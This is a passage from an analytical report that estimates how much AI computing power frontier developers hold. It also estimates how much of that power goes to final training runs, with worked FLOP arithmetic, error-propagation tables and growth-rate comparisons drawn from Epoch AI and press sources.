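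| AI share of Meta's capex | Most that generative AI could take of AI spending |
|---|---|
| 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 52% |

Uncertainty about non-AI spending therefore affects the estimate for Meta twice, through the number of chips Meta bought and through how it divided them. If AI Frontier's 95% share for 2026 also held in 2025, Meta's statement would limit generative AI to about half. The statement was also a plan, made before Meta's expensive campaign to hire researchers in 2025. In mid-2025, analysts estimated that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

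The evidence for a minimum is firmer for the end of 2024. By then Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI computing power, and said it would use them to train frontier models.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

The main figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo that Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo compared the two companies' capacity and put Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As Anthropic's largest rival, OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. Its average across the fleet is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

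The mix of chips has little effect on the estimate. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%. The estimate is also consistent with the known sites. Two Amazon campuses that Anthropic probably had largely to itself held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented other chips elsewhere.

Anthropic's compute spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It spent about 45% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Some of the gap reflects timing, because 40% of Anthropic's spending that year came in the fourth quarter. Trainium chips and TPUs are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. At Anthropic's year-end spending rate of $12.5 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e would have cost about $1.20 an hour each. At $1.60 an hour, Anthropic could have rented only about 890,000. Both quantities are inside Epoch's interval,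 but Anthropic's spending suggests the lower half.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because Epoch AI could count its chips. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e, and the first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. Epoch adds 30,000 to 120,000 for other sites and rented capacity, and gives a one-in-three chance that some of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running. Epoch did not need to make an assumption about sharing, because SpaceX only began renting out the sites in 2026.

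### Models served on partners' clouds

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies, and it isn't obvious whether to count this computing power as the developer's or the cloud company's. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, and Microsoft paid for the chips. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise the total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of this revenue, which weakens the case for including the chips.

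Anthropic records all the revenue from sales through cloud companies, pays for the computing power, and then gives the cloud companies a share of the revenue. Its compute bill therefore already includes the chips used for these sales. The cloud companies' share was $360 million in 2025. Epoch infers that the sales came to roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's computing power.

That proportion has probably risen. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Alphabet's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A nowcast of training compute is better if it excludes chips that a developer cannot move from serving customers to research. That clearly applies to Microsoft's chips, but less clearly to those Anthropic pays for.

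### Less than half of the total

In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. The September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million H100e in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag.

A longer lag of two quarters would bring the share closer to half, with 6.1 million making up 51% of the 12 million running. But a longer lag also means fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. Using the low end of Epoch's range for the share of each company's chips that were running reduces the five developers' total to about 5.7 million H100e, or 47%.

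The sum could also be too low. If all five developers were at the top of their intervals, they would have had 8.9 million H100e, or 56% of the world's total with a one-quarter lag. That is unlikely, because the estimates rest largely on different evidence and would all have to be too low.

The remaining chips ran Google's and Meta's recommenders or were used by smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models, and developers working on image and video generation, biology or robotics. Assigning all of the world's AI chips to the five developers would therefore overstate their computing power by a factor of about 2.6. Counting all of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex as AI spending is a much smaller error, overstating AI spending by 25–33% if the true share is 75–80%.

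### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic's compute spending has grown fastest. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year.

Anthropic does not disclose its power capacity or its mix of chips, and it now pays very different prices for different parts of its fleet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices. It is therefore better to treat the SpaceX contract separately:

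- At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX received about $3.75 billion in the third quarter. At Google's price, that rents about 380,000 H100e.
- The other $6.1 billion or so is equivalent to $24 billion a year. At $1.20 to $1.60 an hour, it rents 1.7 to 2.3 million H100e.

The total is 2.1 to 2.7 million H100e, roughly double the estimate for the end of 2025. Dividing the whole bill by $1.20 would give 3.7 million. Even 2.1 million may be too high if Anthropic bought other short-term capacity at high prices.

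Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more from SpaceX. Its payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which SpaceX expects to do in December, Tom's Hardware reports. At Google's price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027, so a large block of chips could move to a different user within a few months, even if the owner stays the same.

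These rentals reduce what is left for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. Google's contract takes about 280,000, and a smaller one with the developer Reflection AI takes perhaps 50,000. After subtracting these and Anthropic's portion, SpaceXAI would have around 800,000, not much more than at the end of 2025, even though SpaceX's fleet would have nearly quadrupled. An estimate for SpaceXAI based on SpaceX's capex would be too high because it would include the chips rented to others. Google's contract causes the opposite problem for DeepMind, because the formula for DeepMind starts from chips that Google owns and leaves out any that it rents.

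Anthropic's long-term commitments total $900.9 billion, but much of that extends through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is a better guide to its current computing power than the total. It is about 80% above the third quarter's annual rate, and Anthropic may buy short-term capacity on top of it.

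For OpenAI, only a spending plan is available. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's computing power will more than triple, which would put it above 5.2 million H100e by the end of the year. If it quadrupled, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, it would reach about 7 million.

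If the world total follows its trend, about 42 million H100e will be running at the end of 2026. OpenAI would then use 12–17% of them, up from 11% a year earlier. Anthropic would have roughly 3 million after the SpaceX expansion, or about 7%, the same share as before. If DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have kept their combined 16% of the world total and SpaceXAI has about 2%, the five developers would together use around 40%, so the finding that they use less than half probably still holds.

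The 16% is the weakest part of this estimate. Google has said only that its cloud business would get just over half of its AI computing power in 2026, and Meta has not published a comparable split between frontier models and recommendation systems.

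## How much of a developer's computing power goes into training

Developers use most of their computing power for purposes other than training the models they release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its 2024 compute budget on research, but only about 7% on the final training runs of the models it released.

### Five kinds of work

Developers use their chips for:

- inference, which answers users' requests with finished models
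- experiments, which test ideas before the developer commits to a large run, and which include large attempts that never lead to a release
- data generation, in which existing models write or select material for training new ones
- pre-training, in which a new model learns to predict text from a very large collection
- post-training, which refines the pre-trained model, increasingly through reinforcement learning

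In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. A final training run is the pre-training and post-training of a version that the developer releases.

Training used to be easier to distinguish from inference because most of it was pre-training. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share. Much of it is inference, because the model produces many attempts to learn from, so chips doing this work are hard to tell apart from chips serving customers.

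Generated data also makes it unclear what a model's training compute includes. Suppose a large model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP generates the training data for a smaller model trained with 1 × 10^26 FLOP. The smaller model's training compute is 1 × 10^26 FLOP if one excludes the larger model's training and 5 × 10^26 FLOP if one includes it. Epoch AI raises this problem but does not settle it.

Company accounts classify compute by its purpose rather than by whether the chips are doing training or inference. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's research costs include its own use of Claude. When a Claude agent writes code for an Anthropic researcher, the cost counts as research even though the chips are doing inference. As agents take on more of the work, a growing share of research compute may not be used for training.

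### Research and inference

The available figures put research at half or more of each developer's compute spending:

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
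| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from investor documents that journalists saw that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "amortized" research compute, which is one year's portion of a larger cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total for research and training $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the research share 80%. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

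Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 inference cost from a reported profit margin, treating all costs of serving customers as compute. The 2026 figures are more reliable because they come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, but they provide only upper and lower bounds. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers cost at most $2.4 billion and serving free users at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides their cost.

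Research's share of compute spending fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. OpenAI's total compute spending rose about 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, but its research compute rose only about 1.6-fold. Anthropic's total rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and its research compute rose about fivefold. Assuming a constant research share would therefore overestimate the growth of OpenAI's research compute and underestimate that of Anthropic's.

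Anthropic's inference share was low despite strong demand. Its revenue rose 14-fold over the same period, and the company says customers wanted more compute than it had. It could have moved chips from research to customers but evidently chose not to, so the split is a business decision that could change within months.

### How little goes into final runs

To find out how much of OpenAI's research budget went into final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This window is one quarter later than calendar 2024 to allow for the time between training and release. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive model. Epoch thought its run had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

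All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion research budget. Even at the top of all three ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost $1.2 billion, only about a quarter of that budget.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest of such budgets goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released.

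MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated final-run spending. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the research budget still includes work on them. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3% because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not hardware it owns.

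These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the chip time at 40% utilisation and everything else averages 20% utilisation, final runs perform 18% of the operations. An estimator can apply either the 10% to total chip time or the 18% to total FLOP. Multiplying chip time by 18% and then by the final run's utilisation would count its higher utilisation twice.

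For 2025 and 2026, the evidence on research budgets is better than the evidence on final training runs. Anthropic's prospectus gives a research total but, as reported, no figure for individual models. The largest run's share of OpenAI's research compute probably fell in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from $5 billion to about $9 billion.

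### From chips to FLOP

Once an estimator knows how many chips a run used, the calculation is short:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Language models have mostly trained with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) = about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

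At $2 per chip-hour, such a run would cost about $430 million.

The peak speed used in the estimate has to match the precision of the training run. Epoch AI defines an H100e by 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion of those per second, twice its 16-bit rate. Multiplying a chip count of 100,000 H100e by the 8-bit peak would give 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same run. That could be right for a model trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, but it is twice the true figure for a 16-bit run.

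Utilisation is harder to estimate. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large runs stop when parts fail. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the run implies utilisation of roughly a third.

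Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. This lower utilisation matters more as developers devote more of a run to reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s in the example would perform only 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of what they would perform at 40% for the same money.

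### Cluster size is only a ceiling

Developers rarely devote a whole cluster to one run. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s but reported using 32,000 GPUs to pre-train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in that family. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of what the full cluster could have done in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s would take about 48 days to do that much computation.

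A cluster can also perform worse than its chip count suggests, because chips in a large run usually work in step and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX's Colossus 1 mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, so adding up its H100e would overstate the size of run it could support efficiently. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the investment firm Mirae Asset, says xAI moved its core training to Colossus 2.

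Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Running all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation would produce 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. No actual training run is likely to come close, because the site's capacity is split between several uses. In May 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 there while also renting capacity to Anthropic, according to its IPO filing, which Willison quotes. The month before, Elon Musk had written on X that seven models were in training at Colossus 2.

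### The largest known runs

Estimates for individual models vary greatly in quality:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Model size and amount of training text |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | Model size and amount of training text |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models; Epoch calls it speculative |
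| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and statements from xAI |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Not stated |

The estimates for Meta's models are among the most reliable because Meta published their size and the amount of text. A standard approximation counts six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of text:

pre-training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

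Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Estimates from test scores are much less reliable. Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was more than four times too high. The GPT-4.5 estimate seems too low. The middle of Epoch's ranges for cluster size and training duration, at 40% utilisation, gives 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the figure in the table. Even the smallest cluster and shortest duration would reach the table's 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at only 21% utilisation. The hardware evidence is also uncertain, but it suggests that GPT-4.5's training compute was closer to Grok-3's than to Behemoth's.

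Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings. Some observers have suggested that xAI reached 10^27 FLOP, which Transformer considers dubious. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 350 million H100-hours. That works out at about $1.40 per H100-hour, which is plausible for a company that owned its chips.

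OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may well have used more compute than Grok 4. If 100,000 of the GPUs at OpenAI's Texas site ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP if they were GB200s, or 3 × 10^26 if they were H100s. OpenAI disclosed neither the chip nor the duration, and it may not have used all the GPUs at once, so these totals are illustrative and can't be used to rank the model against Grok 4.

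### Why spending and the largest run diverge

Capital spending buys chips for everything a developer does, including inference, so it can rise quickly while the largest training run stays the same size or shrinks. Inference accounted for most of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, with inference costs rising by about $6 billion and research costs by about $3 billion.

Developers also have good reasons to spend extra research compute on experiments. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has argued that a developer should be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run. Larger fleets of chips also make it easy to run many projects at once. A run the size of GPT-4's would now need only about 7,000 H100s for 90 days, well under 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

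Reinforcement learning had an even larger effect, because it allowed developers to get better results from smaller runs. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving applies only to the final run, since developing the methods took many experiments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, describe AI developers as intensely focused on increasing their reinforcement-learning compute.

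Longer runs have the opposite effect, because they increase training compute without extra chips. Running 100,000 H100s for nine months instead of three triples the compute in the example above to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029) if the trend continued. After that, the largest runs could keep growing at the same rate only if developers added chips faster.

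A developer may also delay a training run that it could afford. Anthropic's prospectus says the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its chips and compute bill would have been much the same during the delay.

### Evidence for and against a slowdown

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Record-setting training runs fit this rate closely up to early 2025. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, fivefold annual growth gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, which equals Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

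Since then, the largest training run seems to have grown more slowly. Another 22 months at the earlier rate would put it at about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. All of Colossus 2, at its present size, would need nearly six months to perform that many operations. Any model already released must have trained when the site was smaller, and xAI shared the site with customers, so it is very unlikely that any released model has kept up with the earlier rate.

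Other evidence from 2025 suggests a slowdown. GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT generation using about 100 times the compute of the one before. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most of the best-performing models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some larger models, such as Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals, which weakened the case for spending more on pre-training.

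BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reports the consultancy Omdia's finding that parameter counts at the frontier have grown only about 5% a year since 2021. Parameter growth is a poor guide to compute growth because, by the formula above, training a model of the same size on twice as much text doubles the FLOP. Frontier training compute grew enormously over the same period.

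The main argument that the slowdown was temporary is that OpenAI did not have enough chips for a much larger run. A run of 10^27 FLOP over 90 days takes about 325,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. That was 84% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024, when it also needed chips for customers and experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that tying up even half of its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A year later the same run would have taken 19% of OpenAI's computing power, and it would take about 6% if OpenAI has reached the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s that its 2026 spending plan implies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

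The gains available from small amounts of reinforcement learning compute were also bound to run out. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, after which scaling it up further would take as much compute as scaling up pre-training by a similar factor. For this reason, Epoch expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs supports that forecast. If they were GB200s, they could have matched the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about a month.

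No published estimate of training compute exceeds Grok 4's, but this is weak evidence of a continuing slowdown because developers now disclose so little. Epoch still gives the fivefold growth rate on its November 2026 trends page, but its list of individual models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025. The long-run rate therefore can't show what has happened since.

These estimates together give a rough figure for the missing period. OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million H100e during 2025. If half of that was used for research, and a tenth of the research half went into final runs, those runs used the equivalent of 45,000 H100s for the whole year. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If OpenAI's computing power tripled during 2026 and the shares stayed the same, the total for 2026 would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

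The largest single run would use a fraction of that, perhaps around 10^27 FLOP, or twice as much as Grok 4. You expected in late 2025 that no pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027, which is compatible with this figure if reinforcement learning made up a substantial part of the total. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, mainly because the one-tenth share comes from 2024, before reinforcement learning became a large part of final runs.

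## How large the errors are, and how estimates have compared with later disclosures

An estimate of one training run's compute based on capital spending can easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Most of that error comes from the last few steps of the estimate, where developers disclose least. Spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services adds very little error.

### How errors combine in a product

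Suppose an estimator is 90% confident that a factor's true value lies within a multiple f of the best estimate. With a best estimate of 100 and a multiple of 1.25, the range is 80 to 125. Multiplying several factors also multiplies their errors, but independent errors seldom all point the same way, so some of them cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for independent errors in a sum, the squares add up:

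combined multiple = exp(√Σ(ln f)²)

The formula assumes that a factor is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low by it. These round values illustrate a nowcast of a final training run:

| Factor | Multiple | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of capex | 1.22 | 5% |
| Cost per H100e | 1.25 | 6% |
| Deployment lag | 1.25 | 6% |
| Developer's share | 1.45 | 17% |
| Research share | 1.3 | 8% |
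| Final run's share | 2 | 58% |

The individual errors combine to a factor of about 2.5, so a best estimate of 10^27 FLOP would have a 90% interval of 4 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If every error reached its limit in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of seven.

The errors are squared when they are combined, so the largest one gets most of the weight. Knowing the exact AI share would reduce the combined multiple only from 2.5 to 2.4, while knowing the final run's exact share of research compute would reduce it to 1.8.

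### The chain applied to Meta

Meta is a convenient real example because it owns most of its chips and has disclosed details of one very large training run. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, cites Omdia's finding that AI servers accounted for $20 billion of Meta's roughly $40 billion of capital spending in 2024. Dean expected the servers' share to rise from 50% to 54% in 2025. If buildings and power add half as much again to the spending on servers, the AI share of capital spending is 75–81%. A range of 70–95% covers both this estimate and AI Frontier's higher figure for 2026.

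The cost range is based on $34,000 per H100e for the GB200 and $38,000 for the GB300, and allows for other chips. The ranges for Meta's older chips, the fraction of its chips that are running and Meta Superintelligence Labs' share come from Epoch AI. No one outside Meta has figures for the last three factors, so those ranges are guesses based on other developers. Each result below uses the geometric midpoint of the range.

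| Factor | 90% range | Multiple | Result after this step | Combined multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of capex | 70–95% | 1.16 | $59 billion | 1.16 |
| Cost per H100e | $30,000–47,000 | 1.25 | 1.57 million H100e bought in 2025 | 1.31 |
| Chips owned at end of 2024 | 0.66–1.05 million H100e | 1.26 | 2.40 million owned | 1.23 |
| Share running | 62–90% | 1.20 | 1.79 million running | 1.32 |
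| Superintelligence Labs' share | 33–80% | 1.56 | 0.92 million | 1.68 |
| Research share | 50–85% | 1.30 | 0.60 million | 1.80 |
| Largest run's share | 5–20% | 2.00 | 60,000 for a year | 2.48 |
| Utilisation, 16-bit | 20–45% | 1.50 | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.70 |

The result is the largest run Meta could be expected to do in a year with the computing power it had at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.1 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The combined multiple is lower in the third row because chips bought in 2025 make up only two-thirds of Meta's total, so an error in that year's AI share or cost affects only that two-thirds.

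Epoch's figures for Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 imply that Meta bought 1.48 million H100e in 2025, 6% below the table's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match with an independent estimate would be, because Epoch used Meta's capex to help set Meta's share of Nvidia's sales.

The last steps are less accurate for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta has disclosed. Epoch estimates that Meta's frontier developer had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024. With the same middle values for research, run share and utilisation, that gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times Epoch's figure of 5.2 × 10^25 for Behemoth. One run is weak evidence, and Meta may have trained a smaller model than it could have. But the error is slightly larger than the table's 2.70, even though this test skips the uncertain steps from capex to chips.

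If the AI share were known exactly, the combined multiple for Meta would fall only from 2.70 to 2.69. Ignoring non-AI spending, however, always pushes the estimate upwards. Counting all of Meta's 2025 capex as AI raises the estimate by about 15%, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and moves the whole interval up with it. This increase is small compared with the interval, whose top is seven times its bottom.

### When the AI share would dominate

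The AI share matters more if the estimate stops at the number of chips bought. If the cost per H100e is uncertain by a factor of 1.25, the AI share becomes the larger source of error once its range is wider than about 45–70%. Amazon is close to that point. According to Omdia's figures, as Dean gives them, AI servers made up 33% of Amazon's 2024 spending, which suggests an AI share of around 50% with buildings included. For 2025, AWS's 68% share of additions is an upper limit on the AI share. For 2022, when the five hyperscalers' AI share could have been anywhere from 20% to 40%, the AI share is clearly the larger source of error.

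An estimate of working chips also depends on the deployment lag. If cost and lag are each uncertain by a factor of 1.25, the AI share would need a range of about 40–75% to contribute more to the error than the other two combined.

In the illustrative case for a final training run, the AI share would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction to outweigh all the other sources of error combined. That is a range of roughly 15–90%, which would mean knowing almost nothing about the company's business, and more than that is known about every hyperscaler in 2026.

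### Errors that move together

The formula for independent errors gives too narrow a range if errors tend to point the same way. For two factors with log errors a and b and correlation ρ, the combined multiple is

exp(√(a² + b² + 2ρab))

Two errors, each a factor of 1.25, combine to a factor of 1.37 if they are independent, 1.47 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.56 if they always move together. A negative correlation brings the combined factor below 1.37. For example, a company that bought more of the newest chips than an estimator assumed would have paid less per H100e but might have taken longer to install them, so the two errors would partly offset each other.

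It is often unclear whether errors in different parts of an estimate are positively or negatively correlated. Epoch's model treats the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia and TPU holdings as independent, which gives a fleet of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. If both estimates were too high or too low together, the range would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million. Epoch also notes that Google might buy fewer GPUs when it buys more TPUs, which would make the range narrower than published.

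Correlation matters even more when one estimate serves as a check on another. Nvidia's revenue and chip mix are inputs to the count of chips sold, the estimates of Google's and Meta's fleets, and the conversion of OpenAI's gigawatts into H100e. The memory and packaging calculation takes its chip volumes from Epoch AI's own sales data, so it is not a separate check on the number of chips. When estimating how much memory Nvidia shipped, Epoch AI gave more weight to model runs that fitted Jensen Huang's figure of 4 million Hoppers, so agreement between the memory estimate and Huang's figure does not independently confirm that figure.

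Analysts and forecasters also use one another's work. Epoch's chip prices, rental prices and split of Meta's computing power draw partly on SemiAnalysis's work, as do AI Frontier's AI shares. Epoch and Dean both relied partly on Omdia to divide hardware among companies. Dean extended Epoch's trend in chip efficiency, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's projections. Any agreement among these forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence of their accuracy than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

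One advantage of shared inputs is that their errors largely cancel in ratios. If Epoch has undercounted Nvidia chips everywhere by 7%, correcting this would raise the estimates of both Meta's fleet and the world total, so Meta's share would barely change. OpenAI's share would fall, because its estimate starts from disclosed power and would stay about the same.

OpenAI's power figures, Amazon's Trainium2 count and SpaceX's chip counts are the most independent evidence, because they come from the companies that use or own the chips. The match between OpenAI's power figures and its cloud bill is only partly independent.

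### Growth rates that are easy to confuse

Capex, world computing power, developers' computing power and training runs have all grown quickly, but at very different rates. The table compares 2025 with 2024, or the end of one year with the end of the other:

| Quantity | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' capex | 1.7× |
| AI computing power added during the year | 2.7× |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× |
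| OpenAI's power capacity | 3.2× |
| Five frontier developers' computing power | 4.2× |
| Largest known training run | 13×, or 1.1× from February |

Better chips explain part of the gap between the first two rows. If performance per dollar improved 37%, AI spending must have nearly doubled to buy 2.7 times as much computing power. Total capex rose only 1.7-fold, so AI's share of it must have risen too. If non-AI spending grew 10%, AI shares of about 70% in 2024 and 81% in 2025 would fit. This is weak evidence for those shares, because the improvement in performance per dollar in a single year can differ a lot from the trend. In May 2026, Epoch AI inferred "something like 2-3×" growth in computing capacity from 70% growth in capex.

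By Epoch's estimates, the five frontier developers increased their computing capacity from about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 6.1 million a year later, and their share of all chips sold from about 22% to 31%. Growth ranged from 3.1-fold at SpaceXAI to 5.7-fold at Anthropic, although Anthropic's starting figure is particularly uncertain.

The last row shows how much the choice of dates matters. Of the models covered earlier, the largest released by the end of 2024 was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest by the end of 2025 was Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. Nearly all of that 13-fold increase came with Grok-3 in February 2025. The largest training compute rises in jumps, so growth over a single year is weak evidence of the trend.

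Using the wrong growth rate produces large errors within two years. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Here is what different rates would imply for the end of 2027:

| Growth rate applied | Source of the rate | OpenAI's H100e at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year | Hyperscaler capex | 5 million |
| 2.6× a year | World stock, year to mid-2026 | 12 million |
| 4× a year | OpenAI's recent growth | 28 million |

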